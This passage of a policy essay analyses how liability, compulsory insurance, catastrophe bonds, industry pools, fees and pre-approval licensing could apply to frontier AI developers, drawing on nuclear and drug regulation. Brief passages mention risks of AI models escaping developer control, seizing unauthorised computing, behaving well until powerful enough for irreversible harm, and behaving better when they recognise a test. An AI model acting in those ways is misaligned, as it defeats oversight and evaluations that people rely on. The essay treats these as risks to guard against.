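Most of the instruments that pay victims also depend on liability law, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) warn that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs of their accidents. Contracts can also reduce what a developer owes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A business that paid $100,000 in that period could generally recover no more than that, however much insurance OpenAI carried. Someone harmed by the model who never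 signed the contract wouldn't be bound by that limit, but would still have to convince a court that OpenAI was responsible.

### How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

Suppose a developer spends *x* on care, and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident that does harm *H*. Spending more makes the accident less likely. If the developer had to bear all the harm, it would choose *x* to minimise

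*x + p(x)·H*.

But a developer with assets *A* can't lose more than it owns, so it minimises

*x + p(x)·min(H, A)*,

where *min(H, A)* is the smaller of the two amounts. In both cases it stops spending when another dollar of care would save only a dollar of expected loss. For the whole harm, that happens when *−p′(x)·H = 1*. For a developer whose assets are smaller than the harm, it happens when *−p′(x)·A = 1*. With $50 billion in assets and $1 trillion in harm, the developer counts only 5 percent of the loss.

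Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent and every $100 million spent on care halves it. The developer would stop spending at about $179 million, leaving a 0.29 percent risk. If it counted the whole harm, it would spend about $611 million and cut the risk to 0.014 percent, a twentieth as much. The additional $432 million would prevent $2.7 billion in expected harm, but nearly all of that benefit would go to other people.

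Insurance can narrow the gap because the developer pays for it before any accident. Suppose the developer buys $20 billion in cover, and the insurer sets the premium equal to the expected payout and lowers it when the developer takes more care. The developer then takes into account 7 percent of the loss, $20 billion through its premium and $50 billion through its assets. If the premium doesn't depend on care, the developer still takes into account only 5 percent, so the insurance gives victims more money without making the model safer.

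For a smaller accident, a fixed premium could increase the risk. An uninsured developer facing $60 billion in harm would stand to lose its entire $50 billion. With $20 billion in cover, it would have to pay only $40 billion itself, so it would take less care. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay for part of the damage. Whether compulsory insurance makes models safer therefore depends largely on whether insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

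### Can the developers already pay?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether frontier developers could pay a judgment of about $20 billion, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurance could cover for one company. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each has net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, but that many start-ups plausibly couldn't. He is unsure about OpenAI, which might have to ask investors for more money just after a disaster. He concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, which surprised him because he had previously argued that it was.

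In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. He compares possible AI disasters to Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

They disagree mainly because they assume different amounts of harm. Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments is more than six times Trout's $20 billion and would just cover a loss the size of Hurricane Katrina's, but it is less than 1 percent of the cost of the pandemic. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when Trout assessed it, so his finding is now stronger for that company. In a bankruptcy, victims might not get all the cash, because lenders and suppliers would also have claims on it.

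The $20 billion test suits Trout's question of how much insurance could help, but passing it doesn't mean a developer will take enough care to prevent a trillion-dollar accident.

Trout argues that the biggest developers should have to insure even if they can pay $20 billion themselves, because they neglect catastrophic risks for reasons unrelated to their ability to pay. Preventing a rare disaster seldom attracts customers the way fixing a chatbot's everyday mistakes does. Rivals can copy a developer's safety research without paying for it, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. An insurer isn't racing to release a model, so it may insist on precautions that a developer would skip.

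### Making rivals liable

Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer could not. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

If five developers have $50 billion each and one causes $1 trillion in harm, victims could collect $250 billion instead of $50 billion. The developer that caused the accident would still lose only its own $50 billion, so the rule would not directly make it more careful. But its rivals would have a strong reason to prevent the accident, because it could bankrupt them. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools and agree on audits. He would add an antitrust exemption so that competitors could do this legally.

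But developers guard their methods closely, which makes it hard for rivals to monitor them. The rule could also ruin a careful company because of a reckless one, and it would give established developers another reason to keep newcomers out. Capping each company's contribution would reduce both problems but leave less money for victims.

Normally the rivals would pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, so that it bore as much of the loss as possible. Friedman considers an exception for a company whose failure would be dangerous, perhaps because it was close to a safety breakthrough. The rivals' payments could then be loans. But someone would have to decide which developers qualified for the exception, and every developer in financial trouble would claim that it did.

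### Two insurance mandates

Commercial insurance for AI risks is limited and getting harder to buy. CSIS cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in one copyright settlement.

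Trout describes two ways for a legislature to intervene. One is a broad, shallow mandate, which would require many developers and businesses that use AI to carry around $100 million in cover, mostly for ordinary accidents. Insurers would probably sell it, but he expects them to wait for claims before putting much work into understanding the risks. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would probably insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The parent would still pay for its own accidents, and nobody independent would inspect it.

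He prefers a narrow, deep mandate. A few frontier developers would have to carry at least $2 billion in cover for specified catastrophes, including those involving weapons or critical infrastructure failure. They could not use captive insurers to meet the requirement, and their insurer would need a high financial rating.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer this. Based on conversations with them, Trout estimates that they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars in cover, and that the market would probably fail for limits well above $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool. Either would probably have a monopoly, which would give it more reason to pay for safety research, because competitors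 couldn't lure away customers the research had made cheaper to insure. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return surpluses to its members and could borrow their engineers.

At a premium of 10 percent, $2 billion in cover would cost $200 million a year, ten times as much as the illustrative compliance programme priced earlier. Anthropic's daily revenue is nearly that much. For a company just above the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold, the premium would be about 60 percent of annual AI spending. The mandate therefore has to exempt such companies or require less cover from them. Trout suggests that cover could grow with a developer's activity.

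Even $2 billion is small beside a $1 trillion accident. In the earlier calculation, it would raise the share of the loss that the developer counts only from 5 percent to 5.2 percent, so most of the safety benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions. A discount could also help. A developer that cut its rate from 10 percent to 6 percent would save $80 million a year, enough to pay 200 engineers $400,000 each.

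Compulsory insurance from a monopoly is risky because it amounts to a licence. A developer that can't get the policy can't legally operate. If the monopoly were a mutual, established developers would own the body that decided whether a newcomer could compete with them. A statute should at least require the insurer to cover any developer that meets published conditions, and let developers appeal refusals.

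Insurers can have this kind of power even without a ban on the activity itself. CSIS points to Iran, whose oil exports plummeted after American and European sanctions in 2012 denied liability insurance to tankers carrying its crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload.

### Can insurers tell who is careful?

Cyber insurance is the closest recent test of insurers as private regulators. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance did little to make policyholders safer. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a safeguard was set up. They based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security might pay no less. Insurers that wanted to look more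 closely risked losing customers to competitors that asked fewer questions.

After a cyberattack, insurers often couldn't learn which safeguards had failed. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes kept that information out of the record in case it helped someone sue. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same problems, with even less agreement on which safeguards work.

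There is some evidence on the other side. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, a standard precaution. Trout points out that cyber insurers have usually priced their total risk well. In 2017, claims came to only about 32 percent of premiums, even though the NotPetya attack alone caused $3 billion in insured losses. But an insurer can profit without making anybody safer if it charges enough, and Trout accepts that these totals are little evidence of how well insurers judge individual customers.

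His better evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the specialist pool that insures American reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds.

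Trout's narrow mandate would copy this arrangement, and that would address part of the criticism. A monopoly insurer with a handful of customers can afford thorough inspections and won't lose customers to a competitor that asks fewer questions. But it would still lack data, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes and developers change their models far more often than utilities change their reactors.

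A monopoly insurer may also have a reason to keep standards low. If courts hold a developer liable only for negligence, they will often compare its conduct with normal industry practice. Better practice at one company could then make the insurer's other customers look careless. Trout therefore favours strict liability, which makes a developer pay without proof that it was careless.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI and could gain a great deal from a mandate. He discloses this and says the company did not fund his research. He and the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, also made the case for insurance to a wider audience in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Dattani sits on the board of METR, and both METR and the insurer could supply independent verifiers. A law that required insurance and verification would therefore need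 to stop the same small group of people from both selling the policy and checking the customer. The Institute for Law & AI published a defence of AI insurance by one of the company's employees, in reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, but even this leaves open whether outside verification will become box-ticking.

Governments can supply some of the missing data. Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory incident reports, which the FRONTIER Act would require, although insurers would need access to them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest copying a yearly exercise from terrorism insurance, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a cloud provider. Running the whole terrorism insurance programme costs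 only $4 million to $7 million a year.

Estimating the cost of hypothetical disasters would help insurers predict the size of a loss but not its probability, which they also need to set a premium. It could still prevent the worst surprises. Trout found that insurers did badly when they hadn't thought of a danger at all, as with the September 11 attacks. After the attacks, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of terrorism cover.

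### How nuclear insurance is layered

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for insuring against an AI catastrophe. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance based on it, according to CSIS. Congress passed the Act partly because utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers were not offering any.

The first layer is a private insurance policy. The amount required for a large power reactor rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. ANI's *Insurance* page describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, so it does not reset each year. The statute, as published on OpenJurist, lets the regulator accept self-insurance or other proof of funds instead, whereas Trout would bar AI developers from using captive insurers. The rule published on eCFR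 requires only $2.5 million for some reactors producing one to ten megawatts of heat, a useful precedent for smaller AI developers.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors share the rest. They pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), they can then owe about $158 million for each of the 95 covered reactors, which comes to $15 billion, or $15.5 billion with the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives a total of more than $16 billion. The difference probably comes from a 5 percent surcharge that the law allows on the second layer.

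The Act also caps liability at the total of the two layers. The operator owes nothing beyond that, even if it has the money, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should help. The NRC says the cap encouraged private investment in nuclear power. The cap did this by moving the risk of a very large accident from the industry to the public.

Five AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide. CSIS also warns that a faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once, whereas a reactor accident happens in one known place. If the losses were spread over many companies and months, it could be difficult even to decide whether a single AI catastrophe had occurred. Legislators also cannot assume that the private insurance layer will grow quickly. Trout finds that, after inflation, ANI offers little more cover now than insurers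 did in 1957.

### Three layers and catastrophe bonds for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) adapts the nuclear scheme. Each frontier developer would buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb frequent but non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, the nuclear industry's pool pays for large accidents.

Federal reinsurance would compensate victims well, but if it were free or badly priced, it would subsidise the riskiest developers. Terrorism insurance has a partial remedy for this problem. As Carpenter and colleagues explain, insurers pay a deductible, the government covers most of the losses above a threshold, and the Treasury can recover some or all of its money through surcharges on later policies. An AI scheme could collect the surcharge from developers and charge riskier ones more, but the problem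 of measuring their risk would pass from the insurer to the Treasury.

A catastrophe bond brings in money from investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors put cash into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their cash, which would go towards paying for the damage.

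AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent a year and, because the risk is so uncertain, would demand an additional return of four to six times that amount. The yearly cost would then be 10 to 14 percent of the money raised, so five developers paying $10 million each could support roughly $350 million to $500 million in cover. The proposal suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

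An independent safety index would set part of the price each developer pays for cover. At the initial scale, the effect would be small. On $100 million in cover, the difference between an annual rate of 10 percent and one of 14 percent is $4 million a year, which is about what Anthropic earns in revenue every half hour.

The bond also needs a precise trigger. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing, could release the money quickly, but it might release it when nobody was hurt or fail to when many people were. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after the measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability. A serious AI accident would probably also make investors' technology shares fall, so they would want a higher return on the bond, or they could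 bet against those shares as protection.

### Bonds, fees and spending floors

A posted bond is simpler. The developer sets money aside, or pays a guarantor to promise it, and victims have first claim on it. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion at 8.5 percent and keeps it in safe assets that earn 4 percent. The bond costs it $45 million a year, whereas insurance at Trout's rates would cost $60 million to $100 million. But if a company posts money it already owns, the bond mainly stops it from spending that money before victims can claim it, and doesn't increase what it stands to lose. With a bond, no insurer inspects the company, so it works best alongside a separate audit. A company the size of Tern Labs might not be able to post a $1 billion bond.

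Regulatory fees pay for the reviewers. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* reports that the nuclear regulator's 2026 budget request is $971.5 million and its main hourly rate is $337. At that rate, the 600-day model review described earlier would cost about $1.6 million. Such a fee would protect the reviewing office from budget cuts but give developers hardly any reason to build safer models.

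A levy could slowly build up a compensation fund. One percent of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would be about $680 million a year. Five developers of that size would need almost 30 years to save $100 billion. With a uniform rate, a careful developer would also pay as much as a careless one. Trout makes this criticism of the federal oil-spill fund, which gets most of its income from a tax on each barrel. He thinks such a fund makes sense only with strict regulation.

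A requirement to devote a share of spending to safety would take effect before any accident. In the earlier calculation, a minimum of $611 million would make the developer spend the right amount. But the regulator would have to know how spending affects the risk, and the developer would have to spend the money well.

A spending mandate would also have to define safety spending, because safety work, as Trout notes, is hard to separate from ordinary product improvement. If the law required 5 percent, a developer with a $3.33 billion budget would have to spend $167 million. If it already spent $120 million making its chatbot more reliable for customers, it could relabel that work and add only $47 million. A narrower rule might count only research on catastrophic risks, and only if the developer shares it with others. It could let companies meet the duty by paying into a common laboratory, much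 as American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars. This would support research that a single company has little reason to pay for, because its rivals would share the benefit. The spending still wouldn't compensate anyone who was harmed, so it can't replace insurance.

### Paying for a $100 billion loss

Suppose a model disables part of the electricity grid and does $100 billion in damage. If OpenAI were responsible, its reported $300 million insurance policy would cover at most 0.3 percent of the loss. The table shows what a much more ambitious law might provide, assuming a $2 billion insurance policy, a $500 million catastrophe bond and a pool to which five developers contribute $3 billion each. In this example, the responsible developer has $50 billion left after paying its share of the pool.

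| Source of money | Amount | Loss still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $2 billion | $98 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | $0.5 billion | $97.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $15 billion | $82.5 billion |
| Developer's remaining assets | $50 billion | $32.5 billion |

The developer's assets would pay more than everything else combined. If the law copied Price-Anderson's cap and limited liability to the first three sources, the developer would keep its $50 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear $82.5 billion. Without a cap, Friedman's rule would divide the last $32.5 billion among the other four developers, at about $8.1 billion each if they were equally risky.

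A cap would also greatly weaken the incentive to take care. The developer would take into account at most $5.5 billion of the loss ($2 billion through its insurance premium, $500 million through the price of its bond and $3 billion through the pool), compared with $55.5 billion without a cap. Both figures assume that the premium and the bond's price fall when the developer takes more care. Trout argues that a high enough cap would do little harm, because beyond a certain amount of damage, more liability probably wouldn't make companies much more careful. That may be right for a cap far above $17.5 billion. But a legislator offered an insurance scheme in exchange for a low cap should probably refuse, since victims could end up with less than they would get from ordinary liability.

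### Harm that nobody survives to claim

An insurer's premium for covering human extinction need not reflect the risk, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Trout accepts that such risks are commercially uninsurable, but he hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. That is plausible if both have similar causes, such as weak security or a model escaping its developer's control. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do irreversible damage.

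Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to deter uninsurable risks. To deter extinction risks, courts would have to impose them after a smaller accident that showed how easily a far larger one could have happened. If such near misses were 100 times as common as a $10 trillion catastrophe, a $100 billion penalty for each would create the same expected cost as full liability for the catastrophe. The incentive would still be weaker for a developer without enough assets to pay the penalty, and there might be no near miss before the catastrophe.

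A charge paid in advance avoids both problems. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge developers a premium for uninsurable risks and spend the money on safety. Suppose it valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million and ignored future generations. Extinction would then count as a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a developer that posed a one-in-a-million chance of it each year would owe $80 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely. If the true risk were ten times lower or higher, the right charge would be $8 billion, which Anthropic could pay, or $800 billion, which would amount to a ban.

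## Licences that require proof first: reactors, medicines and rocket launches

American companies already have to show that a nuclear reactor, a new medicine or a rocket launch is safe before going ahead. These programmes have run for decades, so they are better evidence of how this kind of licence works than any AI bill. How much of that evidence applies to frontier AI depends on how settled the safety tests are, how long a product stays on sale, how large the worst loss could be, and how a company funds itself while it waits for approval.

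### Reactors: NuScale's design certification

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets companies settle some licensing questions early. A designer can ask it to certify a standard reactor design, and a power company can get a permit for a site. The power company then needs a combined licence to build and operate the plant, and its application can rely on the earlier approvals.

A company usually talks to the NRC's staff before it applies. The staff check that the application is complete enough to accept, send written questions, inspect the supporting calculations and write a safety evaluation. An advisory committee of experts also reviews the work, and the NRC must then issue a formal rule to certify a design.

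The Oregon company NuScale Power was the first to take a small modular reactor through this process. It applied on the last day of 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its safety evaluation in August 2020, within its 42-month schedule. The certification rule followed in January 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, six years after the application.

NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. The NRC charged about $70 million for more than 250,000 hours of staff time, according to Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts*. So NuScale spent about seven times as much on producing its evidence as on the NRC's review. It had no reactors to sell in the meantime, but the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves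 First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* credits the approval to more than $400 million in federal funding for small reactors since 2014.

In *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the NRC examined why the review had been so laborious. One reason was that NuScale applied before it had finished the design, including the piping. Tests of a new emergency cooling valve then led to numerous design changes during the review. The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues, some due to missing information. They had proposed that NuScale answer questions within 30 days, but NuScale asked for 60 and still missed that goal about 30 percent of the time.

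The NRC also found fault with itself. It gave NuScale a schedule but no cost estimate, and its reviewers didn't always know how much their part of the design mattered to safety, so they spent too long on some minor points. NuScale wanted a formal way to appeal when it disagreed with the staff about what a rule required. The NRC refused, saying companies could already take a dispute to senior managers or the commissioners.

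NuScale's next application, for a larger version of the reactor, went faster. The NRC accepted it on 31 July 2023 and approved it in May 2025, two months early. That took about 22 months, compared with 41 for the first design. Part of the difference is that the NRC spent seven months getting more information from NuScale before it accepted the second application. Measured from submission, the second review took about 29 months and the first about 44. The second was still a third shorter, as one would expect when the reviewers had seen most of the design before.

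Approval did not guarantee NuScale a customer. Its first American project, for a group of utilities in the West, was cancelled before construction began. *Why did the Carbon Free Power Project get cancelled?*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, attributes the cancellation to economic conditions that had been worsening for several years.

### Separating licensing from construction at Vogtle

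Critics of nuclear regulation often point to the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which cost more than twice the original estimate. The NRC approved the site in August 2009 and granted the combined licences in February 2012, according to Power Magazine. The reactors were supposed to start in April 2016 and April 2017. They entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, according to the investment firm Nucleation Capital.

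The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the average staff hours for past reviews, so the cost of licensing can be compared with the cost of the plant. The figures in the first two rows below are those hours multiplied by the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, and the second also includes the average contractor bill.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| NRC review of an average design certification | $57 million |
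| NRC review of an average combined licence | $33 million |
| Extra charges at Vogtle linked to licensing delays, by July 2012 | Over $800 million |
| Original estimate for Vogtle's two reactors | $14 billion |
| Later estimate | Over $30 billion |

The two average reviews cost $90 million together, or 0.6 percent of the original estimate. Delay was much more expensive than the fees. MPR News' *Building costs rise at US nuclear sites* (2012) reports that the plant's builders wanted the owner, Southern Company, to pay them $400 million for licensing delays. Even if licensing caused all of the $800 million, that would be only about 5 percent of the $16 billion increase. The $800 million and the $14 billion come from WFAE (2017), and the later total comes from IEEFA, a research institute critical of the project.

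Construction problems explain much more. The main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. When Georgia Power (2022) added $646 million to its share of the forecast, it said the main causes were a longer schedule, construction productivity, the slow handover of finished systems and the cost of support staff.

Interest made these delays more expensive. If borrowing costs 6 percent a year, a year's delay costs $60 million when the owners have spent $1 billion, and $840 million when they have spent $14 billion. Most of the licensing delay came early, when the owners had spent less, and most of the construction delay came later. For the same reason, an AI developer's longest wait is better placed before a training run than after it, unless the developer has already signed contracts that commit it to paying for the computers.

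The owners also had sources of money that few companies have. Federal loan guarantees reached $12.03 billion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *DOE Loan Guarantee Program* (2019). Georgia's Senate voted to let Georgia Power charge customers for its financing costs while the reactors were being built.

Regulation can add costs beyond fees and delays, because a safety rule can make the plant itself harder to build. Rod Adams, who writes the Atomic Insights blog, argues that a rule about aircraft crashes played a major part in Vogtle's delays. The NRC (2026) has since set expiry dates for what it calls outdated parts of its aircraft requirements, which lends his complaint some support but doesn't show how much the rule cost.

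Idaho National Laboratory's operator says licensing accounts for a significant fraction of the total time and cost of new nuclear systems. This is consistent with licensing's small share at Vogtle, because a review takes a similar number of hours whether the reactor is large or small, and a new design requires more new evidence. NuScale's $500 million would be a tolerable addition to a $14 billion plant, but it was a huge expense for a company that had not yet sold a plant.

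### Reactor reforms since 2024

The NRC has to recover nearly all its budget, apart from some excluded activities, through fees on the industry. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which favours advanced reactors, argued that this slows innovation and limits the NRC's ability to review new designs. Congress responded in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 by reducing fees for developers of advanced reactors. From October 2025, they paid $148 an hour for certain work instead of the full $318. At those rates, 250,000 hours would cost $37 million instead of about $80 million.

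President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to set fixed deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping old ones running, according to Power Magazine.

The order also called for caps on fees to enforce the deadlines. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) introduced the caps in August and left the deadlines to a later rule. A fee cap is an alternative to the default rules in AI proposals. The applicant still waits, but the agency can't bill for hours beyond the cap, so it has a reason to finish. An agency short of money may do so by checking less.

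In March 2026 the NRC also completed a new set of licensing rules for any type of reactor. It had written its older rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. In October it let applicants reuse test data from federal demonstration reactors. A rule published on 3 November sorts contested hearings into three tracks by complexity and sets deadlines for the presiding officials, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* explains.

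The NRC points to early results, including a construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming and a licence renewal in under 12 months, its fastest ever. But it is losing staff while it speeds up reviews. The 2026 budget allows for about 121 fewer staff doing its direct work, and the full hourly rate rose to $337, mainly because the overheads were spread across fewer of these staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the NRC was losing its most experienced people and that "you can only ask them to do so much", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. It will take years to find out whether the faster reviews are as good, because companies still have to build and run the reactors.

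The safety record under the older system is very good. No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial power reactor. The worst accident, a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, had no detectable effect on public health. But that reactor had a licence, so regulators still needed inspections and emergency powers after granting approval.

### What carries over from reactors

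A review as long as a reactor's would clearly be too long for a frontier AI model. A reactor may run for 60 years if the NRC renews its licence, so a 42-month review equals about 6 percent of its working life. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, and a review that took 6 percent of six months would last about 11 days.

The NRC's funding model would also be hard to copy. The NRC plans to recover $818.8 million in fees for 2026, including $630.6 million from annual charges on companies that already hold licences. A new AI authority would have about five companies to charge, and none would already hold a licence.

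Some of these licensing methods would work well for AI. NuScale asked the NRC to approve certain analytical methods separately, through topical reports, so that the main review could rely on them. An AI developer could likewise get its security system or a testing method approved once and cite that approval for every later model. It should also tell reviewers at the start which parts of a model might still change. Testing is the bigger obstacle, because almost everything about a frontier model is unfamiliar. The NRC struggled with even one unfamiliar valve in a reactor whose basic physics engineers had understood for decades.

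### Medicines: trials in stages

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. The company first runs laboratory and animal tests, then sends the FDA a plan for testing the drug on people. It may begin those tests 30 days later unless the FDA objects.

In the first human trials, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find out how the body handles it and what dose is safe. They next test it on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects are common. The last trials before approval may involve thousands of patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. If the results are good, the company applies for permission to sell the drug.

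The default rule therefore changes as more people are exposed. A small trial, where doctors monitor every patient, can start if the FDA doesn't object, but the FDA must approve the drug before it can be sold to millions of people. Legislators could adopt the same rule for AI by letting a developer give a model to a few hundred monitored users unless the authority objects within 30 days, but requiring the authority's approval before general release.

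Even large trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Among 10 million users, that rate would mean 10,000 cases. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA's powers to keep studying a drug after approval and to order new warnings are as necessary as the trials.

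Pre-release tests are more likely to miss rare failures in an AI model than in a drug, because a model may answer billions of requests after only a few thousand tests. A model can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better than usual, whereas a drug works the same way inside a trial as outside it.

### How user fees shortened drug reviews

Before 1992, drug companies often waited more than two years after finishing their trials for the FDA's decision, largely because the agency had too few reviewers. FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* called the delay "a big concern". In 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets the FDA charge companies fees and spend the money on more staff. In exchange, the FDA agreed to meet targets for review times. Its usual target is now ten months for an ordinary application and six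 for an urgent one, plus a two-month initial check for new kinds of drug.

BIO (2026), which represents the biotechnology industry, says the programme has substantially eliminated the "drug lag" and that the United States is now routinely among the first countries to approve new medicines. BIO's members benefit from quick reviews, so they are not neutral judges. But they also have to pay the programme's fees, so their praise suggests that they presumably find the fees worthwhile.

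The fee for a US drug application that includes clinical data was $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year, plus an annual charge of just over $400,000, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*. The trials usually cost far more than the fee. If AI developers paid the same application fee on 30 submissions a year, it would raise $129 million, about five times the cost of the 82 reviewers in the earlier staffing example. One fee would equal about 34 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Hiring qualified reviewers would still be difficult, but a lack of money need not cause a queue.

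Congress also tried to stop the fees from replacing public money. According to the FDA's 2025 financial report, the agency may collect and spend the fees only if its general public funding stays at or above the 1997 level, after an adjustment. It must also spend at least as much public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, again adjusted. Without such conditions, Congress could cut the FDA's public funding by as much as companies paid in fees, and reviews would get no faster.

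### Dependence on the industry's money

About half the FDA's budget now comes from fees. Some people worry that this makes the agency reluctant to disappoint the companies that pay its staff. The FDA has some protection, since a company can't choose a different regulator or withhold the fee because it dislikes a decision. That makes its funding arrangement much safer than one in which each AI developer picks and pays its own verifier.

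The industry's influence comes mainly from the law's renewal. Congress must renew the drug fee programme every five years, or the FDA can no longer collect the fees. The current term ends on 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will pay for. The FDA says these talks do not cover policy, but companies can press for faster reviews and more meetings, which aren't always clearly separate from policy. In February 2026, industry representatives questioned why the FDA had spent more fee money on its payroll in a year when it cut staff (Eglovitch 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). The question was fair, but it meant that a company with applications before the FDA was helping to examine the pay of the agency's reviewers.

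Reformers disagree about whether to lower the FDA's fees. Martin Makary, as FDA commissioner, said in 2025 that he wanted to reduce them because they are a barrier for small companies. Yale researchers, quoted in RAPS's *Yale experts urge reforming, not gutting PDUFA*, replied that layoffs and proposed budget cuts had made the fees necessary. They want to keep the fee revenue but change how the system works.

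An AI fee would create the same problem with fewer payers. Hundreds of companies pay the FDA, whereas five frontier developers might each provide a fifth of an AI authority's fee income. If one stopped releasing models, the authority might have to dismiss reviewers. Congress could reduce this dependence by making the fee permanent, setting its formula in the statute, and paying for a minimum number of reviewers from taxes.

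### What carries over from medicines

Staged release and fee-funded reviewers both carry over well to AI, but the time allowed for review does not. Drug companies can tolerate a long wait because a patent keeps competitors from selling the same drug for years, and federal law can restore up to five years of patent time lost to trials and review. AI developers have no comparable right to stop a rival from releasing an equally good model. The best open models are only about four months behind, so a ten-month review could last more than twice as long as the developer's lead.

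AI developers have another advantage over many drug companies. A frontier developer can usually keep selling its existing models while it waits for approval of a new one. A young drug company may have nothing to sell until its first approval, so it must rely on investors' money for years.

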